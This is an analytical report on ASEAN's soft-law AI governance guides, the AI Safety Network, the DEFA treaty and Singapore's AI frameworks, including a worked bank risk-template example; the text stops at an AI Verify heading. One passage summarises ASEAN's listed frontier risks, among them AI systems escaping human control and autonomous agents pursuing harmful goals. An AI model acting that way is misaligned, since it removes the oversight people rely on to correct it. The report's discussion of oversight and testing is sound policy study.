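# ASEAN's voluntary approach to AI governance and the safety of deployed models

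## How ASEAN makes rules and how guidance can reach a deployed model

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. It was founded in August 1967 and has its secretariat in Jakarta. Its newest member, Timor-Leste, joined on 26 October 2025, fourteen years after applying, according to ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025). Members cooperate on trade, security and culture, and since 2024 ASEAN has also published guides on the use of artificial intelligence. Companies and governments can ignore these guides without penalty. Whether such guidance changes how deployed AI systems behave depends partly on how ASEAN works and partly on who in each country decides to give the guidance some force.

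### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN's members set out their common rules in a treaty, the ASEAN Charter (2007). The highest policy-making body is a summit of heads of state or government, which meets twice a year. Councils of ministers work beneath it, and ASEAN's chair passes to a different member each year. Article 20 makes consultation and consensus the basic principle for decisions. In practice, a text goes forward when no government objects, so a single government can hold it up or have it softened. If consensus fails, the leaders may decide at the Summit how to reach the decision.

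The Charter's "ASEAN Minus X" formula lets most members go ahead with an economic commitment while others stay out for a time, but only if there is a consensus to use the formula.

Article 2 commits every member to non-interference in the others' internal affairs. Members tend to follow this principle even when the stakes are far higher than in technology policy. At the November 2026 summit in Manila, the leaders stood by their plan calling for an end to the violence in Myanmar and agreed to pursue it through further engagement with the country, according to AsiaOne's *ASEAN to continue 'constructive and principled engagement' with Myanmar* (2026).

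Unlike the European Union, ASEAN has no central legislature that can pass regulations applying directly in its member states, and no equivalent of the EU's Court of Justice to rule on them. It also has no regional AI regulator. ASEAN's Charter does oblige members to pass the domestic laws they need to meet their obligations under it, and it sets out how to settle disputes. Members first try to resolve them by talking, and disputes over economic agreements go to a separate dispute-settlement protocol. If a dispute stays unresolved, it goes to the Summit. The Secretary-General, who heads the secretariat, monitors whether members comply with the outcome, and a member affected by another's non-compliance can also turn to the Summit. These procedures are for disputes between states, so a borrower wrongly refused a loan by a faulty AI system could not use them.

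Responsibility for AI policy lies with ASEAN's digital ministers and, below them, a meeting of senior digital officials and a Working Group on AI Governance. ASEAN's leaders have also declared an ASEAN AI Safety Network. MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian government body that championed the network, says in *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* that it will support the senior officials' meeting and the working group once it is running. The network will also be voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

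Deciding by consensus makes ASEAN's binding rules slow and cautious, but members can still agree to them when they want to. They signed the binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) on 14 November 2026. In *From Paper to Practice*, the economist Kristina Fong (2024) comes close to treating the voluntary approach to AI as inevitable. Fong argues that because ASEAN has no central legislature and its members' capacities are so uneven, anything more ambitious than a light-touch guide "would miss the mark". But Fong also records that ASEAN put business innovation ahead of other aims when it released its first AI guide, which is a policy preference rather than a constitutional limit.

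ASEAN members do differ widely in the strength of their institutions. Fong compares them on the World Bank's percentile rankings for 2021, where higher is better. The high-income members averaged 89.0 for the rule of law and 90.9 for regulatory quality, while the upper-middle-income members averaged 57.5 and 63.9. Vietnam scored 48.6 for the rule of law and Myanmar 5.8. Singapore's authorities could fairly easily enforce a duty to audit AI systems, but the same duty might go unenforced in Myanmar. The figures are five years old and measure the general strength of institutions, not their ability to supervise AI. They are also a poor guide to which governments will legislate. In mid-2024 Fong found that Vietnam had only mentioned AI governance in wider plans, but the country has had a binding AI law in force since 1 March 2026.

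The countries rank differently again on how ready their companies are. Fong cites a survey by the network-equipment maker Cisco in which larger firms in Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand rated themselves better prepared for AI than firms in Singapore did. These self-ratings may reflect confidence as much as preparation. Still, a country can have capable regulators and hesitant firms, or the reverse, and the same regional guide has to serve both kinds of country.

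### Who holds the model and who answers for it

Soft law means written guidance or declarations that set expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own. A binding rule is a duty in a statute, regulation, licence condition or treaty that an authority or court can enforce. The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (the 2024 Guide), which the digital ministers endorsed in February 2024, is soft law, and so is the expanded guide on generative AI that followed in January 2025 (the 2025 Guide). The 2024 Guide makes adoption voluntary and leaves all existing and future laws in place (ASEAN, 2024), although ASEAN's Secretary-General called it a "baseline standard" in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao Kim Hourn, 2025). Most members had taken a similar approach at home by mid-2024, when the *ASEAN for Business Bulletin* described their approach as soft and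 "more voluntary" (ASEAN, 2024).

Developers and deployers have the most influence over what happens to a model. A developer, which some laws call a "provider", builds and supplies a model or AI system. A deployer, such as a bank, hospital or ministry, puts the system to use. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. Deployed model safety is how well an AI model in public or commercial use avoids causing harm, and it includes the work people do to test, monitor and correct the model.

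In Southeast Asia, a model's developer and deployer are often in different countries. American and Chinese companies build many of the models used there, especially general-purpose ones such as the large language models behind chatbots. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes this pattern for Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions together. A few well-funded companies create the leading models, and other countries adopt them whether or not they suit local needs. Cost explains much of this. The paper cites a projection that training a prominent model will cost a billion dollars by 2027, which is more than most research institutions anywhere can afford.

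This changes which companies a government can enforce rules against. A local bank has a licence that can be revoked, an office that can be inspected and staff who must answer letters from the central bank. The company in California or Hangzhou that trained the model may have none of these in the country. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, a local firm can download and run the model without the developer knowing. A government can try to block a foreign service, but that cuts off harmless uses along with harmful ones.

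The region's voluntary frameworks tend to follow the same pattern. According to *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia* (2025), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Indonesia's guidance addresses businesses and operators of electronic systems, and Singapore's addresses organisations that deploy AI. Malaysia's has a wider audience that includes developers, policymakers and end users. In its summary of the 2024 Guide, the Asian Development Bank assigns accountability for AI systems' decisions to deployers.

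Rules that apply only to deployers can greatly improve the checks around a model but leave the model itself unchanged. A deployer can choose which model to buy, test it on local cases, filter its inputs and outputs, have staff review its decisions and switch it off. It usually cannot retrain a model that it reaches over the internet, look at the training data or stop the developer from replacing the model with a new version overnight. ASEAN partly acknowledges this in the 2024 Guide, under which deployers who buy from developers have to work with them to achieve transparency.

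### From a guide to a deployed model

Suppose a bank in the region scores loan applicants with a system from a foreign developer. ASEAN's 2024 Guide advises deployers to test such systems regularly for bias and correct what they find. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that many kinds of organisation take part in international AI talks, but states keep the decisive say over how they implement soft law. Within a country, however, companies, buyers and judges can also give guidance some force. There are six main routes by which ASEAN's advice could affect the bank's loan decisions.

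**The bank adopts the guidance.** Its board writes regular bias tests into company policy and assigns someone to run them. Only the bank's own management can enforce the policy, and management can drop it in a bad year. If the bank falsely advertises that it follows the 2024 Guide, a consumer authority may be able to act against the claim where national law allows. ASEAN's stated reasons for companies to adopt the guidance are trust and closer alignment with international standards. Fong points to the costs, which are highest per head for the smallest firms, and to the shortage of specialists. Fong cites a survey of privacy professionals in which 41 per cent of open compliance and technical privacy posts took more than three months to fill.

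**A buyer writes the guidance into a contract.** The bank can make the developer promise test results, notice of any change to the model and help with repairs. The advice then becomes a contractual duty that the bank can enforce through a court or an arbitrator. This is one of the few ways a local organisation can bind a developer abroad. Natorski relays a classification of AI governance that treats contracts and licensing as a separate category, alongside ethical codes, standards and international agreements. ASEAN's Model Contractual Clauses, a template for moving data across borders, are a precedent, and Fong sees room for more region-wide tools like them. But the terms depend on the buyer's bargaining power. A large bank may be able to negotiate, while a small clinic that buys access to a popular model will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The loan applicant is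 not a party to the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

**Governments can enforce guidance through procurement.** A ministry or state-owned bank can make bias testing a condition of bidding. The purchasing agency can enforce the condition by rejecting a bid, withholding payment or ending the contract, and a public auditor may check whether it did. Governments are large customers and can ask for more than most private buyers. The condition covers only what the state buys, although a developer that has test results for one customer can easily show them to the next.

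**A sector regulator inspects against the guidance.** A sector regulator, such as a central bank, supervises one industry under powers that predate any AI rules. It may tell banks that it expects them to manage the risks of automated lending, then ask to see their bias tests at the next inspection. The guidance carries no penalty, but the regulator can use its ordinary powers to order corrections, impose fines or restrict a licence, so banks tend to treat its expectations as close to compulsory. Singapore supervises its banks this way. The foreign developer feels the pressure indirectly, through the questions its customers have to answer, and a company that needs no licence may not feel it at all.

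**A court treats the guide as the standard of reasonable care.** If a rejected applicant sues, the judge in many legal systems will ask whether the bank took the care a reasonable bank would have taken, and a published guide is evidence of what that care involves. The applicant enforces the standard through the court and can win compensation. This is an inference from general negligence law, not from decided AI cases in Southeast Asia, and the region's legal systems differ. The applicant can sue only after the harm, and has to find out that an AI system made the decision and then prove that missing tests caused the loss. Fong wants more attention to remedies after harm occurs but warns that some members lack the basic laws needed to support them.

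**A legislature can turn the guidance into statute.** For example, a parliament could make bias testing compulsory for lending systems, name an authority and set penalties. The authority and the courts could then enforce the duty against every company it covers, including those that would not have tested voluntarily. ASEAN encourages national authorities to draw on the 2024 Guide when they make policy, so it seems to have had something like this in mind. A statute can also name foreign developers, but its effect on them depends on whether they have staff, assets or a legal representative in the country, or care enough about the market to comply.

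The routes can also work together. Voluntary adoption by a few large banks may show a regulator what is practicable, and the regulator's practice may later shape a statute. But a government may instead cite a voluntary guide as a reason to delay legislation. A guide's status as soft law is therefore little help in predicting its effects, which depend on the routes open in a given country and industry and on whether anyone is using them.

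### Three questions about any safety measure

Assessing any guidance or law means finding out whether it recommends or requires a specific safety practice, whether organisations carry out that practice, and whether the model behaves more safely as a result.

A practice is specific if an outsider could check whether a company had done it. An outsider could check "Test the lending system for bias every six months and record the results", but not the 2024 Guide's recommendation to "develop trust with stakeholders", since almost any company could say that it complies. This is by far the easiest of the three questions to answer because it requires only the text of the document.

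Even when guidance is clear, a company may not follow it. The bank may never have heard of the guide, may lack the staff to run the tests, or may expect that nobody will check. It may also do something related, such as setting up an ethics committee, and report in a survey that it has adopted the guidance. Checking whether companies followed the guidance requires evidence of what they did, and most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. Binding rules can have the same problem, since a regulator without inspectors will not know who is complying.

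Even when a company carries out a practice, it may not make the model safer. The bank may test the model on the records of salaried customers in the capital and then lend to farmers and market traders, whose incomes the system misjudges. It may find a bias and not fix it, or fix it and then receive a new version of the model with a different fault. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the weakness, can fail in similar ways. If the testers work in English and the customers write in Khmer, a good result is weak evidence of what the customers will see.

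It is also hard to show that models became safer as a result of ASEAN's guidance. They can become safer for unrelated reasons, such as a developer improving its training for customers everywhere, and companies may have had the recommended practice before the guidance existed. The 2024 Guide describes six organisations that had put AI governance measures in place, among them the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek and Singapore's Ministry of Education. These cases show that such measures are feasible in the region, but they are not evidence that the guide led to them, because the organisations had acted before it came out. Crediting the guidance would require knowing what the same companies would have done without it, or at least comparing them before and after it, or with similar companies that it did not reach.

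## What the regional documents ask for

DEFA, the digital economy treaty, is the only binding regional text that covers AI. What a text asks for matters as well as its legal status, because a company cannot act on advice that names no specific actions, and a binding treaty can require very little of the governments that sign it.

### The 2024 Guide

ASEAN's 2024 Guide is for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, classify or recommend, such as those that score credit or suggest products. It covers "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", which excludes weapons but leaves it unclear whether systems with both civilian and military uses are covered. ASEAN left generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, mostly to a later document. Much of the guide draws on Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and on texts by the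 OECD, UNESCO and the European Union.

The seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. They are more useful where ASEAN specifies actions. Under transparency, it asks deployers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to keep an audit trail of how the system reaches its decisions. Under security and safety, it asks them to assess risks and carry out "relevant testing or certification" before deployment, list the security tests they will run, and prepare a plan for responding to attacks. If the system makes unsafe decisions, a person should also be able to step in, or the system should be able to shut down safely. Accountability includes documenting and correcting errors. Human-centricity is the vaguest of the seven,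 but it includes a warning against dark patterns, designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make.

Four components turn the principles into company routines: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. Internal governance sets out who is responsible for what and may include an ethics board, although ASEAN accepts that a board may be too much for a small company.

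Most of the advice that bears on safety falls under operations management. ASEAN recommends using separate datasets to train, test and validate a model, and testing whether its results disadvantage particular groups. It also recommends adversarial testing, which means feeding the system unexpected inputs to see how it fails. After launch, deployers should decide how often to monitor the system, what to measure and what result should make staff raise an alarm. They should watch for data drift, which occurs when the people the system is used on stop resembling those in its training data. After retuning a model, they should test it again in conditions close to real use.

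ASEAN advises deployers to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot and to give them a way to complain. ASEAN also considers it reasonable to let people ask for a human review of fully automated decisions that could affect them significantly.

The recommendations to national governments instead cover five areas: training workers, supporting AI start-ups, funding research, promoting governance tools to businesses and raising public awareness. In practice, this means measures like grants, subsidised courses and open government data. None of the five areas is about inspecting companies or investigating harm. At the regional level, ASEAN proposed a working group on AI governance, guidance on generative AI and a collection of cases showing how organisations apply the guide.

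### How much human involvement a system needs

The 2024 Guide's main method for managing risk is to match human control to potential harm. Deployers rate how likely a system is to harm people and how severe the harm would be. ASEAN suggests that they consider how many people the system affects, whether the harm is reversible and whether those affected could get redress. It leaves each industry to define harm and decide how to calculate it.

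A system that rates low on both scales poses minimal risk and can run with little human intervention. A medium-risk system needs either full or supervisory human control. A high-risk system needs careful evaluation and tight control so that it cannot make dangerous decisions by itself.

Human involvement takes three forms. With a human in the loop, the system only makes recommendations and a person decides, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis after seeing an AI prediction. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can take over, like the driver of a car in self-driving mode. With a human out of the loop, nobody can override the system. ASEAN's example is an algorithm that recommends products to shoppers.

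ASEAN plots severity and probability on a grid of four boxes, but its definitions of risk levels do not quite fit the grid. High risk means high severity "and/or" high probability, which taken literally covers three of the boxes. Minimal risk takes the fourth, which leaves none for medium risk. Elsewhere ASEAN recommends a human in the loop for systems that rate high on both scales. Two careful banks could therefore follow the same guidance and give the same tool different levels of oversight.

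ASEAN also lets deployers consider whether a person could be usefully involved at all. It gives high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as cases where having someone approve each decision would be impractical. Both can do serious damage, so a high-risk system may still operate without a person approving each decision.

Even when a person makes the final decision, they may be a weak check on the system. ASEAN warns of automation bias, in which staff get so used to a system being right that they approve its occasional errors without noticing. A loan officer who approves four hundred recommendations a day formally oversees the system but may add little scrutiny.

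### A bank fills in the risk template

Annex A of the 2024 Guide is a risk assessment template, which ASEAN adapted from a self-assessment guide by Singapore's data protection commission. It has 39 questions in five groups: the system's objectives, internal governance, human involvement, operations and communication. Operations accounts for 23 of them. Each question has a blank space for the response and a column of practices to consider, though for a few questions that column has only "N.A."

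The table shows how a bank's staff might work through the template before launching a tool bought from a foreign developer to screen applications for small loans. It covers nine of the template's topics, and the answers and records are invented.

| Question | The bank's answer | Evidence on file |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool have a clear purpose, and do its benefits outweigh its costs? | Yes. It will cut the wait for a decision from five days to one. | Project brief and cost-benefit analysis |
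| Who is responsible for what? | The credit team sets the lending rules. The data team handles accuracy and security. | Committee minutes and job descriptions |
| How probable and how severe is the harm? | Wrongful refusals are fairly likely. Severity is medium, because applicants can try another lender. | Risk assessment |
| How much human involvement is appropriate? | A loan officer makes every final decision. | Written procedure |
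| Do the data fully represent the people the tool will judge? | No. Most records come from salaried workers in cities. | The developer's summary of its data |
| Will the bank test the tool on different demographic groups? | Yes. | Test results by sex, region and occupation |
| Will the bank monitor the tool and retune it when necessary? | Yes, every quarter. | Monitoring plan and error log |
| Will an independent team try to reproduce the results? | No. | None |
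| Can applicants ask questions or give feedback? | Yes, through a hotline. | Call records |

If the bank filled in the template honestly, it would learn that the developer trained the tool on data from the wrong customers, and it would have to name someone to deal with that. Without the template, it might have discovered the problem only after a year of bad refusals.

But the template sets no minimum test result. Suppose the bank tests the tool on past borrowers who repaid in full, and the tool approves 82 per cent of the salaried workers and 57 per cent of the market traders. The bank can record both figures, note that a loan officer reviews every case, and launch the tool the next day. It can also launch before running the test, because the question is whether it *will* test the tool, and the bank can answer yes if it only plans to.

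The bank's severity rating is just as open to dispute. A consumer group might rate the harm as high because a trader who cannot get a bank loan may end up with a moneylender. The bank has no obligation to consult the group, and its own rating stands.

Two of the 39 questions concern something close to outside scrutiny. One is whether an independent team will try to reproduce the results from the bank's documentation. The bank can answer no, as it does here. Even a yes would show only that the results are reproducible, which can also be true of a tool that consistently turns down good borrowers. The other is whether the bank keeps records that would help internal and external assessors. Keeping such records prepares the bank for an assessment but does not commit it to having one.

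The bank does not have to show the completed form to anyone outside, including ASEAN, regulators and the applicants. ASEAN does recommend keeping such records for audits, and notes that they will be useful if someone challenges the company. A central bank or a court could also demand the form under its own powers, and the bank would then find it hard to explain a gap it had recorded but not fixed. This gives a cautious bank a reason to fix the gap, but also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer short answers.

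The foreign developer may not cooperate either. ASEAN suggests that deployers ask for a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests. If information about an off-the-shelf product is unavailable, deployers should judge how much that matters and whether they can still use the product. Missing information could be decisive for the bank, which needed the developer's data summary to answer the question about representative data.

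### Specific practices and general aims

Someone with access to the bank's files could check whether it had followed much of the 2024 Guide's advice, such as using separate data for training and testing, comparing results across demographic groups, recording where its data came from, telling applicants about the tool and offering a human review. But ASEAN also wants AI systems to pursue human "well-being, nutrition, happiness", and no audit could establish whether a loan tool had done that.

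Most of the specific practices still have no stated amount or frequency. Testing should be "rigorous", bias checks "regular" and reviews "periodic". An outsider could confirm that the bank ran a test, but could not use the guide to show that one test a year on two hundred records was too little.

The wording is also weaker in the template than in the principles. Under the fairness principle, deployers *should* test regularly for bias and correct it. Beside the question about demographic groups, Annex A advises companies only to "consider whether it is necessary" to test the results of different systems. The body of the guide calls for testing robustness before deployment, while the annex has the company consider whether adversarial testing is relevant. A company that used only the template, which is the part designed for everyday use, would be following the weaker version.

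In one of the firmest sentences, ASEAN says developers and deployers "must reasonably avoid" letting protected characteristics such as gender or ethnicity drive an AI system's decisions, although it encourages them to use the same data to check for bias. Checking is sensible because deleting a trait does not remove its influence. A postcode or an occupation can stand in for ethnicity, which ASEAN describes as proxy bias. If the bank obeyed the "must" by deleting ethnicity from its records, it would have no way to find out whether its tool discriminates.

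### The 2025 Guide on generative AI

The 2025 Guide supplements the 2024 Guide but is for different readers, ASEAN's own policymakers. Its recommendations concern what ASEAN could do as a region, and it makes none to national governments. The opening chapters include some advice for companies, such as setting measurable standards for acceptable output and stopping a system from answering prompts outside its intended purpose. The recommendations all come under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore", and following them all would mostly produce forums, guidelines and shared definitions.

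ASEAN takes its six risks from the 2024 Guide, which had already sketched them:

- convincing mistakes, such as wrong medical advice
- false information and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential data
- biases that a model picks up from its training data

These are all risks that a bank, school or ministry could meet with an ordinary chatbot.

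One page, titled "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", covers frontier risks, which come from the most advanced models, and systemic risks. The frontier risks include models that help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, systems that escape human control, and autonomous systems that pursue goals in ways that harm people. The systemic risks include job losses, threats to privacy, and AI's use of energy and water. In January 2025, ASEAN reported a broad consensus that current technology could not pose a risk of loss of control, and a continuing debate about when it might. AI agents that work for long stretches with little supervision have since become ordinary commercial products, so readers in late 2026 cannot assume that this judgement still holds.

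The rest of the document makes little use of the frontier page. ASEAN wants future security guidelines to take account of AI-written phishing messages and computer code, and otherwise advises further study. It does not propose a capability level at which a developer should stop and run extra tests, or suggest that anyone ask developers for their safety evaluations. This may be realistic given ASEAN's limited leverage over foreign developers, but it could have asked deployers to find out what the developers' tests had shown.

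The recommendations on testing are the most concrete. ASEAN sees value in having outsiders test models, because a company's own results are less credible. It also thinks that reliable methods are still being developed and that the region needs enough independent testers. It proposes developing shared benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, for the region's languages and cultures, and agreeing on a list of preferred testing tools. A benchmark in Khmer or Lao would be useful, since anyone could run a model on it and publish the score. ASEAN does not recommend that companies pass such a test before releasing a model.

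On incident reporting, ASEAN aims for a common understanding of what an AI incident is and how organisations should track, document and report one. It suggests borrowing terms from cybersecurity and the OECD, and matching the amount of reporting to the severity of the incident. Suppose the bank's chatbot shows one customer another customer's balance. The 2025 Guide treats this as the kind of event the bank should manage and record, but does not specify whom to notify or by when. A national law on data breaches might specify both, as ASEAN acknowledges, but it might not cover a chatbot that gave dangerously wrong advice without leaking any data.

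Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. ASEAN proposes to support it by bringing researchers together, sharing findings and connecting the AI safety institutes that some members have set up. The recommendation does not mention funding for new research. It could still help a small research community avoid duplicating work, but any effect on deployed models would be indirect.

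The strongest language is in the section on identifying AI-generated content. ASEAN wants "policies and enforcement measures" to accompany technologies such as digital watermarks, because people can remove or alter the marks. But it takes on only the sharing of good practice itself and leaves enforcement to governments.

### The Roadmap and the AI Safety Network

ASEAN's digital ministers approved the Responsible AI Roadmap and the 2025 Guide at the same time, in January 2025. Secretary-General Kao has described the two as giving members practical tools for implementing responsible AI. On that description, the Roadmap helps governments that want to act, and a government that does not use it breaks no commitment.

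The ASEAN AI Safety Network has a slightly firmer basis, since the leaders themselves adopted the declaration on it in October 2025. The declaration opens with the members' shared interest in unlocking AI's potential while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). According to CADE, the Network's functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines and support national and regional safeguards. These are services to governments and include no powers to inspect a company, demand a model for testing or order a correction. The Network is voluntary and non-binding, so it could not enforce such an order anyway.

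The declaration also left ministers to work out how the Network would operate and to find lasting funding, while Malaysia, its main sponsor, had to return with a formal proposal. The Network was expected to launch in 2026, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as reported in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The ministers' own declaration from that meeting supports cooperation through the Network but puts the Working Group on AI Governance in charge of collective safety efforts, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*.

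In July 2026, the Secretary-General was still presenting the declaration's adoption as the achievement (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). The Network's staff size, budget and completed work remain unclear. These announcements establish a mandate and a host city but do not show that the Network has tested a model or handled an incident, so there is no basis yet for crediting it with any effect on deployed systems.

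It could become useful without legal powers. A small technical team that tested popular chatbots in the region's languages and published the results would give regulators and buyers information that many of them cannot produce themselves. That would take specialists and steady funding, both of which the declaration left for later.

### What DEFA requires on AI

Negotiations on DEFA began in September 2023 and ended at a meeting of senior economic officials in late May 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026). *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) and *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) describe DEFA as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy.

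The label "legally binding" applies to the treaty as a whole and does not settle what the AI article requires. Treaties often mix firm obligations with soft ones, and both kinds are binding. If an article says members "shall ensure" that companies test high-risk systems, a government that passes no rule requiring those tests is in breach. If it says members "shall endeavour to cooperate" on AI, a government can comply by sending an official to a meeting twice a year.

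The available evidence suggests that the regional documents ask for cooperation on AI. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) places AI under the heading "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", where the aim is to set up ways for regulators to cooperate so that standards and rules keep up with the technology. When the talks ended, ASEAN (2026) again listed AI as an example of an emerging technology, in a summary that also covered payments, digital identity, data governance, online safety and the movement of skilled workers. Neither the 2023 aims nor the 2026 list of topics includes a duty to test models, report incidents or withdraw unsafe systems. According to Cepeda, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that the first projects could be digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

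Negotiators may have toughened the AI article in the intervening years, and what it requires would depend on its exact verbs. Until those show otherwise, it is safer to assume that DEFA obliges governments to cooperate on AI but does not oblige any company to make a model safer. Some people had hoped for more. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, published by ERIA, a research institute that advises governments in the region, presented the treaty as a chance to embed AI-related commitments. It reported that only six members had explicit AI strategies and described fragmentation as the result.

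It is also uncertain whether one government could bring a dispute against another over the AI article. Treaty drafters often exclude cooperation provisions from dispute procedures, so ASEAN's procedure for economic disputes may not cover the article. If it does, the complaining government would have to prove that the other had failed to cooperate, which is difficult when the duty is vague.

DEFA will enter into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after signing, and will replace a 2019 e-commerce agreement. It may not bind every member on that day. BusinessWorld reported before the signing that each country would put the text through its own approval process and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. Countries that are ready may also start a particular initiative and let others join later, and Gan said the pact reflects how unevenly prepared members are, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries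 sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). Any early work on AI under the treaty could well involve only a few members.

### Flexibility and monitoring

Critics of the guides object more to the lack of follow-up than to the guides being voluntary. ASEAN suggested five tasks for the Working Group on AI Governance, including developing tools, supporting training and keeping up with new technology, but did not include finding out whether companies use the 2024 Guide. ASEAN does call for periodic reviews of the text to keep it in line with new regulations and technical advances, but it could revise the guide without learning whether any bank had changed its testing.

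The same gap affects remedies, which are Fong's concern. A regulator can spot a pattern of harm only if it receives reports, and a risk assessment kept in the bank's files helps neither the regulator nor an applicant seeking redress.

ASEAN has a reasonable case for flexibility. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a shop's recommendation engine need different tests, and a rule that suited one would be wasteful or useless for the other. Small firms cannot afford the committees that a large bank can. The 2024 Guide also observes that AI capabilities are outpacing the tools for checking them, so a detailed testing rule could soon be out of date. ASEAN hopes that following international standards will spare companies from meeting different demands in each country. In July 2026, the Secretary-General described the aim as a balance between AI's economic advantages and its risks.

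All of this supports letting companies choose their methods, but it is a much weaker argument for having no information about what they chose. ASEAN could let a bank design its own bias test and still ask it to publish the result. It could also run a voluntary survey of companies every year. Companies would describe themselves too favorably, and those with the worst systems would probably not reply, but even a poor survey might show over time whether testing was becoming more common.

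The 2025 Guide describes a South Korean scheme for assessing the ethical impact of AI services that ASEAN could use as a model. Like ASEAN's guides, the scheme supports companies' voluntary commitments, but a national research institute carries out the assessments to make the results valid and reliable. In 2024, the institute was due to pilot them on services that generate video. The Working Group could do something similar with Annex A by inviting companies to submit their completed templates and having independent specialists check a sample. A specialist checking the imaginary bank's template would see the figures for salaried workers and market traders side by side, and could ask why the bank had launched the tool anyway.

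## Singapore: voluntary frameworks, testing tools and existing law

Singapore wrote much of the material that ASEAN adapted for its 2024 Guide, and it is a good case for studying what voluntary guidance can do when capable institutions support it. Singapore has no general AI statute. The government publishes voluntary frameworks, provides free software for testing AI systems, and relies on older laws and sector regulators for enforcement. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets policy, and one of its agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), writes most of the guidance.

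### The three Model Frameworks

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. The framework covers AI that predicts or classifies, and ASEAN later reused its four components in the 2024 Guide. In an October 2025 reply to Parliament, MDDI (2025) summarised it as guidelines for making AI systems explainable, transparent and fair, with designated oversight roles and a process for managing risks such as algorithmic bias. An outsider could check whether a company has assigned someone to oversee its AI, but whether the system is fair depends on how the company chooses to measure fairness.

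A second framework, for generative AI, followed in May 2024. It pays more attention to developers than the 2020 framework does. Its nine topics include how developers and deployers should divide responsibility, what data goes into training, how companies should report incidents, when outsiders should test a model, and how to mark AI-generated content. Much of it is an agenda for governments and the industry as a whole, so it gives individual companies fewer instructions than the earlier framework.

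The third is for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user instead of only producing text. The minister, Josephine Teo, announced it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps: assessing risks and limiting the agent's powers, keeping people accountable at critical points, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and helping users act responsibly through transparency and training.

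Under the first step, a retailer that lets an agent answer complaints and issue refunds would cap the amount the agent can refund and restrict the customer records it can open. The second step requires more judgment. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in May that organisations should identify checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. They should also tell users upfront that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can access.

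These recommendations are more specific than most of the advice in ASEAN's guides. A customer can see whether the retailer disclosed the agent, and an auditor can see whether the software stops at the cap. But the retailer still decides where to put the checkpoints. It may regard a refused refund as reversible because the customer can complain, even if the customer has instead given up and gone elsewhere. Automation bias, which Computer Weekly names among the risks the framework is meant to address, can also lead people to approve the agent's actions without properly checking them.

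Compliance with the framework is voluntary for organisations that build their own agents and for those that buy them, but they remain legally accountable for what the agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. An organisation therefore cannot blame its agent if the agent breaks a law, but it is not legally accountable for a harm that no law covers. Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked in May what would cause the government to make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors. MDDI named no trigger in its reply, but promised to keep monitoring how sectors use agents and to adjust the framework as necessary.

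IMDA's newest guidance, the *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* (July 2026), is narrower and easier to check. It encourages companies that offer public chatbots to publish an "info card", which it compares to a medical label. The card explains in plain language what the chatbot can and cannot do, how the company may handle users' data and how to report problems. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026), companies should publish the card when the chatbot becomes available and update it after significant changes.

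Anyone can check online whether a card exists, and a journalist could compare the cards of ten chatbots in an afternoon. But a card is only the company's own description. IMDA chose to focus on applications rather than the underlying models because most consumers use applications, so a bank and a clinic could both publish accurate cards for chatbots that run on the same faulty model.

### AI Verify and the tests for language-model applications

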